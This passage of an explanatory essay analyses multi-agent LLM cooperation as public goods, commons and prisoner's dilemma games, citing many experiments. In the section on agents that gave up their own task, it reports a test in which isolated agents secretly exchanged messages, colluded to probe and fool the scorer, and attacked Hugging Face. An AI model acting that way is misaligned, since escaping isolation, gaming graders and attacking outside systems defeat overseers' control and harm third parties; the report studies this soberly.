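| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 49 | 31 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The bonus makes c negative, so sending becomes dominant even for an agent that values only its own revenue. With the bonus, o3 completed 100 tasks instead of 34, which suggests that a lack of personal reward was part of the reason it had completed so few. But o3 still reached only half of the possible output, even though both its own interest and its instructions favoured sending. The bonus was also large. It paid the sender 40 per cent of a piece's average value, which is $2,500 because four pieces make up a $10,000 task.

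The protocol helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more than the bonus did, even though it changed no payoffs. An agent with a real incentive to withhold information would still have had that incentive after reading the protocol. These two models had apparently not worked out the obvious routine from a general instruction to cooperate. That is a problem of habit or skill, and a few lines of text can largely fix it.

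Hiding the board should help if agents withhold because they treat the revenue figures as a ranking, and so act as if k were positive. There is little sign that it helped o3. Its output rose from 34 tasks to 42, which is within the variation between runs, and the share of requests it answered fell from 60 to 51 per cent. GPT-5-mini improved more clearly. However, the change that hid the board also removed public system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier notes, so it is unclear how much of any effect came from the ranking.

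All eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The most similar tests of newer models use different tasks, so they can show whether agents still fail to share information but cannot be used to update the figures above.

### Facts that nobody asks for

In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, agents knew which pieces they lacked and who had them. Often, though, an agent doesn't know that a colleague holds a decisive fact, and the colleague doesn't know that the fact is decisive. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that the whole group knows favour a wrong option, while facts known only to individual members reveal the right one.

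Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four Claude agents in August 2026. The agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of trials, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

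Going by Anthropic's description of the task, no agent had anything to gain by withholding a fact. Anthropic compares the failures with those of human groups, in which members either never mention what only they know or mention it but don't insist on it once the others agree. The group's vote alone doesn't show which of these happened. Only the first is withholding, because in the second the member shares the fact and the group ignores it.

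*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) compared groups of agents, each holding some of the facts, with single agents that had all of them. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, the groups were right 30 per cent of the time and the single agents 81 per cent. In one task, a group had to choose where to evacuate people, and the right answer was North Hill. Every agent knew that a mudslide had blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but only one knew that a dam was about to release water towards the bridge on the way to West City, and only one other knew that a supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town.

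On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in the first round. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 4 to 93 per cent, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17 to 98 per cent. These models could evidently reason from the facts once they had them, so the groups had been failing because their agents didn't bring all the facts out.

Telling agents to share all information worked less well, raising the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on three tasks from 23 to 47 per cent. A short routine did better. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and later summed up the evidence before voting. With this routine, GPT-4.1 groups were right 80 per cent of the time on the set of 18 tasks, although nobody had told them that their information differed.

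Groups of people had similar trouble in the same study, getting the three tasks right 39 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60 per cent for individuals who had all the facts. Neither the people nor the models had a reason to hide anything, so the most likely cause is that groups tend to focus on what everyone already knows. Claude Mythos 5's high score suggests that more capable models may overcome this, but capability made no clear difference in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues.

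### Habits of writing things down

Agents can also fail to share information because they don't know that anyone else needs it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared place to store notes. The prompts described the store as part of each agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation, so neither could finish without a number from the other.

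Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's notes in all 50 trials when the prompt included an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted that clause, the agents read the notes in only 1 of 50 trials. The agents had checked for notes once, before any had been written, and did not check again. A second team member rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got the same two results.

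Models also differed in whether they wrote down their half of the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read one another's notes in all 40 valid trials, but Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in only 2 of 50, mainly because they rarely wrote any. The Sonnet 5 agents had no way of knowing that another agent wanted their number, so their wrong answers alone don't show that they were hoarding information.

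Some recent models share a lot of information without being told to. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model estimate the same eight mathematical functions from a few data points each. They scored each agent only on its own accuracy and told it that a message board was available, but not who else might read it. Posting used one of an agent's 160 steps and earned it nothing directly, so c was slightly above zero and k was zero.

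GPT-6 Astra groups nevertheless posted about 35 messages per run, GPT-6.1 Sol groups 28 and groups of Google's Argon 4 about 29. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Argon 4's average score rose from 0.63 without the message board to 0.94 with it. A perfect score is 1, and an agent that always guesses zero gets 0.5. Self-interest could explain some of the posting, because an agent may share its data to get data in return, but not the differences between models, since all of them faced the same payoffs.

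### When helping has a real cost

None of these experiments gave agents much reason to withhold information, but the one in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) did. Each of two agents had to choose an option in its own case, where the most attractive option was secretly unsafe. Only the other agent could discover the hazard, by paying a fee f and giving up a reward of 0.35 for its own work. It could then post a warning. Each agent earned 0.15 for a correct final choice and another 0.50 if both chose correctly. If both agents know how to use a warning and neither guesses the hazard, each agent's payoffs are as follows.

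| Payoff | What the agent does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| T | does its own work, gets a warning | 0.50 |
| R | helps and gets a warning | 0.65 − f |
| P | does its own work, gets no warning | 0.35 |
| S | helps and gets no warning | −f |

For a fee of f, greed is f − 0.15 and fear is f + 0.35. The game is a stag hunt when the fee is below 0.15 and a prisoner's dilemma when the fee is between 0.15 and 0.30. Above 0.30, the game is a deadlock because the warnings cost the pair more than they are worth.

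OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid to help 99 per cent of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4 per cent at 0.40. It kept helping well past the fee at which doing its own work earned it more, and almost stopped once the pair had nothing left to gain. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped less as the fee rose, doing so 46 per cent of the time at 0.30 and 13 per cent at 0.40.

Malenfant then ran a second test, which varied the agent's share of the team's reward and used a scripted partner that guaranteed success if the agent helped. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gained from helping only if its share was above 45 per cent, although the team gained at any share. This time GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly, never helping when its share was just below the threshold and always helping when it was just above. The same model had acted in the team's interest in the full game, so its choice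 evidently depended on how the task presented the payoffs.

Claude Fable 5 changed in the opposite direction. In the second test, it helped in 98 per cent of the decisions where helping caused it a net loss, even though it could correctly identify the choice with the higher payoff for itself. In its stated reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. In the full game, with a fee of 0.10, it helped only 27 per cent of the time and mostly kept the reward for its own work.

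The risk that help would be wasted may explain the difference, since helping was certain to succeed with the scripted partner but not with a real one. But Fable 5 broke the required answer format in about half of its full-game trials, so some of its failures there may have been unrelated to payoffs.

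## When does it pay an agent to leave shared work to others?

Suppose three coding agents maintain one program, and each has a spare hour a day. An agent can spend the hour on its own tasks or on reviewing changes that all three depend on. An hour of review saves the group 90 minutes of debugging, spread evenly, so each agent saves 30 minutes. The reviewer spends 60 minutes to save 30, while the other two each save 30 minutes without doing any of that review.

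Economists call this a public goods game. Each of N agents has one unit of effort, which it can keep or contribute. Every unit contributed produces r units of benefit, which all N agents share equally, including those that kept their effort (the shirkers). If k of the other agents contribute, an agent's payoffs are:

payoff from contributing = r(k + 1)/N

payoff from shirking = 1 + rk/N

The gain from shirking is 1 − r/N. It doesn't depend on k, so shirking is dominant whenever r is below N: it is the better choice for an agent whatever the others do. Each agent gets r if all contribute and 1 if all shirk, so all contributing is better than all shirking only if r is above 1. There is therefore a dilemma when r is between 1 and N. In the review example, N is 3 and r is 1.5, and the payoffs in hours are as follows.

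| Other agents that review | Payoff from reviewing | Payoff from shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

An agent gains half an hour by shirking in every row, but if all three shirk, each ends up with 1 hour instead of 1.5. With two agents, this is the donation game, with a cost of 1 − r/2 and a benefit of r/2. If r were below 1, reviewing would take more time than it saved, and the game would be Deadlock. If r were above N, a reviewer would get back more time than it spent, and the game would be Harmony.

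To know whether an agent gains by shirking, one has to compare its payoff with what it would have got by reviewing instead. Comparing the payoffs of different agents in a group doesn't show which of these games they are in, because a shirker always ends up exactly one hour ahead of a reviewer. Both get the same share of the benefit, but only the shirker keeps its hour. This remains true if r is 3.6, although a shirker would then gain 0.2 hours by switching to reviewing.

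### Larger groups

Adding agents to a group weakens each agent's incentive to contribute if the group divides a fixed benefit. Suppose an hour spent clearing a backlog of bug reports saves the group 90 minutes in total, split equally among however many agents there are. The agent that does the work gets back 30 minutes in a group of three, but only 3 minutes in a group of 30.

Reviewing widely used code is different because each additional agent that uses the code also benefits. If an hour of review saves every agent 30 minutes, a reviewer in a group of 30 still gets 30 minutes back, so it gains no more by shirking than before. But r has risen from 1.5 to 15, so the group loses 15 hours of savings for each hour an agent withholds.

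The two cases also differ in how much concern for others would solve the problem. If an agent gives the other agents' payoffs a weight of α relative to its own, it prefers to contribute when α is above (N − r)/(r(N − 1)). This threshold is one half for the three reviewers. In a group of 30, it rises to about two thirds for the backlog but drops to 1/29 for the widely used code. Agents that gave one another's time 4 per cent of the weight of their own would therefore review the widely used code.

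### Work that only one agent needs to do

Testing a shared build often has a different structure, because a second run of the same tests adds nothing. Suppose that running the tests takes an agent 20 minutes and prevents a fault that would delay each of three agents by 30 minutes. An agent gains 10 minutes by running the tests if nobody else will, but wastes 20 minutes if somebody else will. Shirking is therefore not a dominant strategy, and the game is a three-player version of chicken.

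If the agents can't communicate and all follow the same rule, in equilibrium each runs the tests with a probability of 18 per cent, and the probability that nobody runs them is 54 per cent. With ten agents, these probabilities are 4 and 64 per cent, so adding agents makes it more likely that nobody tests the build.

A rota solves this problem without enforcement. The agent whose turn it is expects the others to do nothing, so it gains 10 minutes by running the tests. A rota for code review would need enforcement, because each agent would still gain 30 minutes by skipping its turn.

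### Early software agents that shared tasks

Long before language models existed, researchers studied programs that divide up work. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, considered programs, built by different companies, that can each save effort by exchanging tasks. For example, two delivery agents with letters for the same streets could each cover half the streets. Rosenschein and Zlotkin looked for negotiation rules under which a program designed only to minimize its own work would still behave well, without assuming that the programs would be helpful.

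In their model, agreements are binding, so an agent can't promise to deliver letters and then not deliver them. It can still gain by hiding a letter or inventing one during the negotiation, since the division of work depends on what each agent reports. *Protocols for Negotiation in literature*, a set of seminar notes, lists further assumptions in the book: agents ignore future negotiations, can do the same tasks at the same cost, and can't pay one another.

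Sandip Sen's *Reciprocity* (1996) simulated agents that delivered packages and could expect to deal with each other again. An agent already heading the right way could carry another's package with less effort than a separate trip would take. When asked for help, an agent weighed the extra effort against the balance of past favours between the two. Agents that took help and never gave it gradually lost their helpers, and over enough deliveries they did worse than agents that returned favours. Reciprocity works only if an agent can tell who helped it and can refuse to help a particular agent. The reviewers in the example above can't withhold help from one agent, because a reviewed program benefits everyone who uses it.

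*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated groups of 10, 50 and 100 agents that produced goods for a market. Each agent chose how much to produce, and overproduction lowered the return for all. Some agents could also give away part of their earnings, split equally among the others. Total earnings rose with the number of sharers, but agents that kept everything earned more than those that shared.

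Belzner and colleagues conclude that a self-interested agent has no rational answer to whether it should share. But their evidence compares sharers with defectors in the same group, and defectors can be ahead even when an agent would do better by sharing. The comparison is a better guide in a group of 100, where one agent's switch probably makes little difference to the group's total output. If an agent did do better by defecting, the rational answer for a self-interested agent was to defect.

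### Language models with the option to punish

The agents in *The Sharer's Dilemma* used an optimisation procedure to seek the highest payoff, but language models may not seek it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven agents in one group, an agent got back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so in a single round it earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others contributed.

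Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment cost the recipient 3. An agent gained 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. If each of the other six agents spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18 tokens and be worse off. However, punishing is also shared work, because the punisher pays a token and everyone benefits if the shirker reforms. Each agent therefore does better if someone else does the punishing.

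The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens, how often agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and the average payoff per round. The last five rows are for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Tokens contributed | Contributed 5 or fewer (%) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
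| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over the 15 rounds. The four models without extended reasoning became more cooperative. Contributions from o1-mini fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview were unstable, switching between contributing and shirking.

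People in the 2006 experiment that this one was based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the reverse. The model o3-mini at high effort, which came closest to using rewards and punishments equally, earned 37 tokens a round. That is less than the 40 each agent would have got if nobody had contributed or punished, probably because its punishments destroyed more than its contributions produced.

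The title attributes shirking to reasoning, and some of what the models wrote supports this. When o1-mini chose the group without sanctions, it explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct. Llama wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximise "the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong about the payoff from contributing, although Llama also mentioned that others might reward the contribution. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from models that had not worked out that they would earn more by shirking.

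But the experiment compared different models, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so other differences in training could explain the results. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The prompt also gave the agents rules but no goal, so neither keeping tokens nor giving them away went against instructions.

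### Hundreds of agents

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, in much larger groups. Asking a model for a decision in every round would have been expensive, so they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using synonyms such as "opportunistic" and "prosocial". The researchers ran the resulting 9,216 programs, written for three games, in groups of 4 to 256 for 20 rounds. Each program could see how many agents had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

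In the public goods game with r = 2, groups of Claude or GPT programs did much worse once the share of collective strategies fell to about 40 per cent, because many of these contributed only if enough others did. When most of the GPT programs were selfish, hardly any agent contributed. Gemini's programs did fairly well even when all of them were selfish, because they often contributed until the last round.

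Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who tended to copy other users whose agents had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare ranges from 0, the lowest possible total payoff, to 100, the highest. In the collective risk game, every agent receives a benefit of 2, but only if at least half the group contributes.

| Game | Group size | Collective users (%) | Welfare |
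|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40 | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18 | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9 | 23 |

Total welfare in this game is lowest when the group falls one contributor short, because nearly half the agents have then contributed for nothing. If no agent in a group of 64 contributed, welfare would be 24. The large groups, with welfare of 23 in the last row, therefore did no better than if everyone had shirked.

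Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some consisted entirely of collective agents, which earned well and attracted imitators. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective by chance, but practically no groups of 64 will be. In the public goods game, agents in small groups also had more incentive to contribute. Because r stayed at 2, a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of four, but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. This difference in incentives applies to work like the bug backlog, where more agents divide a fixed benefit, but might not apply to widely used code. In the collective risk game, the benefit to each agent doesn't shrink as the group grows, yet large groups still did badly.

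These results also depend on users copying whoever earns most. An operator that runs all the agents could instead keep the strategies that do best for the group.

### Shirking or caution in shared code

Evidence from agents doing actual work is harder to interpret. In its research on multiagent systems, Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which then had to be merged into the main version of the program.

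Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. The agents worked on the same files, made conflicting changes, and then abandoned many of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

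An agent that stays out of other agents' files could be shirking. Fitting its work to everyone else's takes time and benefits the whole group, so the agent might gain by leaving that to others. But staying out can also be a sensible way to divide the work, because it prevents conflicts that would waste the other agents' time as well as its own. Such conflicts were common with the older models. In that case, staying out serves both the agent and the group.

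Showing that agents shirked would require finding work that the group needed, that nobody did, and that would have left the agent doing it worse off. Anthropic didn't measure payoffs, and its measure of sharing only records who wrote which parts of a file, so an agent that spent hours reviewing other agents' changes without editing them would look as isolated as one that ignored them. The games' poor quality and baffling interfaces are weak evidence that nobody took responsibility for the whole, because Sonnet 5's games were bad too, and Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste. Caution therefore seems a likelier explanation than shirking. Even clear neglect of shared work wouldn't prove that the agents gained from it, since the o3 agents in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues failed to help when they had nothing to lose by helping.

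### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents have joined in shared work instead of leaving it to others. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on many agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents wrote to one another and in their private reasoning.

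Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the agent's run. An agent could therefore use its submission to collect information about the scorer, but only the other agents would benefit. In terms of the public goods game, the contributor received none of the benefit and gave up any remaining chance of succeeding at its own task. As long as it had any chance left, its dominant strategy was not to contribute.

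Several agents took part anyway. Some of them believed they had no chance left, because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated until others pressured it, and then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another put off its promised experiment for two hours before apparently giving in, though METR did not confirm that it went ahead. The agent that had first proposed such experiments cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too great for the likely benefit.

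These agents seem to have considered what they themselves stood to lose, though they may also have given some weight to the group's benefit. But they were mistaken about the loss, because as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they feared. Some may therefore have given up a real chance of a passing score.

METR also had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, which could help them with their own tasks, and 21 mentioned helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. The labels, which METR didn't check in detail, suggest that self-interest was the more common motive.

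In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for the agents' sacrifices. Training may have made the agents agreeable and so easy to pressure, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or their developer may have rewarded them in training for a group's success. Agreeableness can't be the whole explanation, because the earliest volunteers came forward as soon as they read of the idea, before anyone had started recruiting. A group reward could explain this, since it would favor giving up one's own task whenever the group gains more than it loses. METR's report doesn't establish which explanation is right.

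Whatever its cause, this cooperation was bad for OpenAI, the agents' principal. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and would have been better off if all of them had shirked the shared work.

### Donations between agents

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents' goals, which nobody did in the METR cases. It simulated agents running on five small language models. Agents used energy for every word they generated, and larger models used more. On each of 30 days, an agent could attempt a job to earn energy, donate energy to another agent, or do nothing. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working unless another agent donated some.

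A donor gave up energy and a day's work, and the recipient did not have to repay it. In the main experiment, no agent donated when prompted to maximise its own energy. When agents were prompted to maximise the total energy of all agents, one model used 29 per cent of its actions for donations, three others used between 3 and 13 per cent, and the largest model used none. Donors sometimes ran out of energy themselves. In a version where large models used no extra energy, no agent ran out, and none donated under either goal. The agents therefore donated only to rescue one another.

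The change in the prompt had a large effect, but the rescues probably didn't serve the goal the prompt set. Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models. In the competitive version, where nobody donated, these two had earned only 0.55 and 0.38 units of energy from jobs for every unit they spent. Reviving them took energy from agents that could earn more than they spent and gave it to agents that couldn't. As in a donation game where the cost exceeds the benefit, the group would probably have had more energy if the donors had kept theirs and gone on working.

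This experiment had only five runs per condition, so the smaller differences are unreliable. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested larger models in seven other settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for other agents when helping them meant giving up less.

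## When does it pay an agent to over-use a shared resource?

Suppose an organisation gives two agents a shared pool of API credits, which pay for calls to an outside service such as a language model, and refills the pool every morning. Each agent can hold back by using a cheap model where that is good enough, or over-use the pool by sending every task to the most expensive one. An agent that over-uses the pool finishes 3 extra tasks in the morning, but uses up credits that would have paid for 4 tasks in the afternoon. Each agent loses 2 of those 4 tasks. An agent's payoff is how many more or fewer of its own tasks it finishes than on a day when both hold back.

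| Payoff | What happens | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation, T | the agent over-uses alone | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Reward, R | both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment, P | both over-use | 3 − 4 | −1 |
| Sucker payoff, S | the agent holds back alone | −2 | −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gains 1 task by over-using the pool, whatever the other does, but if both over-use it, each ends the day 1 task worse off than if neither had.

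More generally, let over-use gain an agent g and do total damage d, spread evenly over N agents, including the one that caused it. If k of the other agents over-use the resource, an agent's payoffs are:

payoff from over-using = g − d(k + 1)/N

payoff from holding back = −dk/N

An agent gains g − d/N from over-use, whatever k is, so over-use is dominant when g exceeds d/N. If every agent over-uses the resource, each gets g − d, which is worse than if all had shown restraint when g is below d. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when g lies between d/N and d. It is Deadlock when g is above d and Harmony when g is below d/N. The structure is the same as in the public goods game, with restraint as the contribution.

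### Why more agents make it worse

An agent with its own pool would bear all the damage from over-using it, losing 4 tasks to gain 3, so it would hold back. When agents share a pool, over-use benefits the agent that does it because the others bear part of the damage. The table keeps g at 3 and d at 4 and varies the number of agents. Its last column gives the weight an agent would have to put on the others' payoffs, relative to its own, to be indifferent between the two actions.

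| Agents | Own share of the damage | Gain from over-use | Weight on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2.96 | 0.75 |

To remove the temptation, a fine would have to exceed 1 task in the group of two and nearly 3 tasks in the group of 100. A pact to hold back benefits its members only if more than three quarters of all the agents join, which means at least 8 agents out of 10, or 76 out of 100.

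In these figures, the total damage from each act of over-use stays the same as the group grows. If each act instead made every agent lose 2 tasks, the temptation would stay at 1 task however large the group, as with reviews of widely used code.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a team of agents sharing a similar pool of credits. Reid and colleagues argue that no single agent in the team has an incentive to conserve, which is true if g exceeds d/N. But the damage depends on how scarce the credits are. If the pool usually lasts until it resets, an extra call harms nobody. In their example, one organisation owns the whole team, so it could score the agents on their combined output. Reid and colleagues warn that when separate organisations share a pool, one whose agents conserve credits will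 lose out to those whose agents don't.

Willis and colleagues mention that, outside the laboratory, programs gathering training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting websites, and their combined traffic took some of the sites down. This was over-use, but not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma among the companies running the programs, because much of the damage fell on the sites' owners and ordinary users, and a company that already had its copy of the data had little to lose if a site went down.

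### Resources that regrow

Unspent credits are worthless after the reset, but fish left in a stock produce more fish. An agent that will need the stock later may therefore lose by depleting it, even if it cares about nobody else.

Suppose over-use gives an agent 3 units immediately but lowers the resource's total yield by half a unit in every later round. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round away, relative to the same payoff now. The total discounted damage is then 0.5γ/(1 − γ), and the condition for dominance is the same as before.

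| γ | Total damage, d | Game for two agents | Game for four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 0.90 | 4.5 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | Harmony | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | Harmony | Harmony |

So patience can remove the dilemma, but agents in a larger group need more of it. Very impatient agents aren't in a dilemma either, because by their own standards they are better off if they all over-use the resource.

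The example assumes that an agent's restraint saves the same amount whatever the others do. If the others are about to empty the resource, restraint may save nothing, and the game can then be a stag hunt.

Economists reached similar conclusions about fisheries, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues recount in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). In H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model, which leaves out future periods, open access wastes the surplus a fishery could produce. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay made "the tragedy of the commons" famous. In 1993, Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram showed that if self-interested users give the future enough weight, they need not deplete a resource that regrows.

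Regrowth protects a resource less well in large groups. In a game that Willis and colleagues ran for 20 rounds, each agent took either a modest share of a regrowing stock or twice as much. If three agents always took the modest share, a fourth that always took double would collect about 46 units, instead of 40 if it also took the modest share. In a group of 64, a single agent that always took double would collect about 79 units instead of 40, because one agent's excess barely reduces the stock. They again simulated users who copied whoever earned most. Welfare ended at 91 on their scale of 0 to 100 in groups of four, but at 15 in groups of 64.

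### Draining a shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether language models would preserve a resource they depended on. Four agents each produced a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night. They could store the surplus in their own batteries or add it to a shared reserve. At night, an agent could switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand and request from the reserve whatever its battery didn't cover. If the reserve fell short, the agent had to buy expensive power from the grid. Each agent's surplus was 2.75 kWh less than it needed at night, so the four together were short by 11 kWh.

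The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest. Once empty, it did not regrow. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the speed of regrowth, setting its peak at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. Peak regrowth exceeded demand at the first setting (abundance), equaled it at the second, and fell short of it at the last two (scarcity), where demand was 1.1 and 1.2 times peak regrowth.

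Each agent's prompt included the instruction to "maintain your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts" and a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's past choices, and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds. Each run used four copies of one model, with ten runs per model at each setting.

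All three models preserved the reserve when the resource was abundant, and preserved it almost perfectly when regrowth just met demand. When the resource was scarce, all three ran the reserve down. The gap in the table is the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve regrows fastest, as a percentage of that level.

| Model | Gap, demand 1.1 × peak | Gap, demand 1.2 × peak | Early requests ÷ peak regrowth | Round when first empty |
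|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2 | 39.4 | 1.04 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24.1 | 45.5 | 1.48 | 17.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 1.11 | 14.3 |

The last two columns describe the scarcer setting. Requests there averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth across the three models over the first 12 rounds, and 29 of the 30 runs ended with an empty or nearly empty reserve.

The figure of 1.21 doesn't mean that the agents took more than they needed. Under the experiment's rules, four agents that stored all their surplus, switched nothing off and asked the reserve for whatever else they needed would have requested 1.11 times peak regrowth on average and emptied the reserve in about round 14. Grok's results match both numbers, so its agents apparently met their own demand in full every night. Gemini's figure is probably higher because its agents put some of their surplus into the reserve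 and then asked for it back, and the figure counts requests without subtracting contributions.

The agents over-used the reserve mostly by failing to cut back. It would have lasted if each agent had cut its use by only about 0.5 kWh a night. Once it was empty, each agent was short by 2.75 kWh every night. For every model, at least 93 per cent of the grid power its agents had to buy was bought in the second half of the run.

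Faster regrowth did not help when demand rose with it. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent, but made no significant difference to the other two models.

### Were the energy agents in a prisoner's dilemma?

If only tonight's electricity counts, asking for all of it is the dominant strategy. But the prompt gave the agents a longer objective, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested agents would do if they also valued later rounds. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the calculated policies kept the reserve from falling below its most productive level, even under scarcity. With γ at 0.90, they produced a gap of 58.2 per cent at the scarcer setting, almost the same as Grok's. The models therefore behaved like selfish agents that gave too little weight to their own future, and selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion.

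On this reading, the agents weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because patient agents would have served their own objectives by keeping the reserve going. Helping the agents foresee the consequences of over-use might then be enough to prevent it.

Two approximations make the calculation less conclusive, however. The solver stopped when no agent could gain more than about 5 per cent by changing its policy. It also let agents randomise between policies, but calculated the reserve's level over time as if all four followed the average policy, so the reserve might still run out under some of the combinations that the agents would actually draw.

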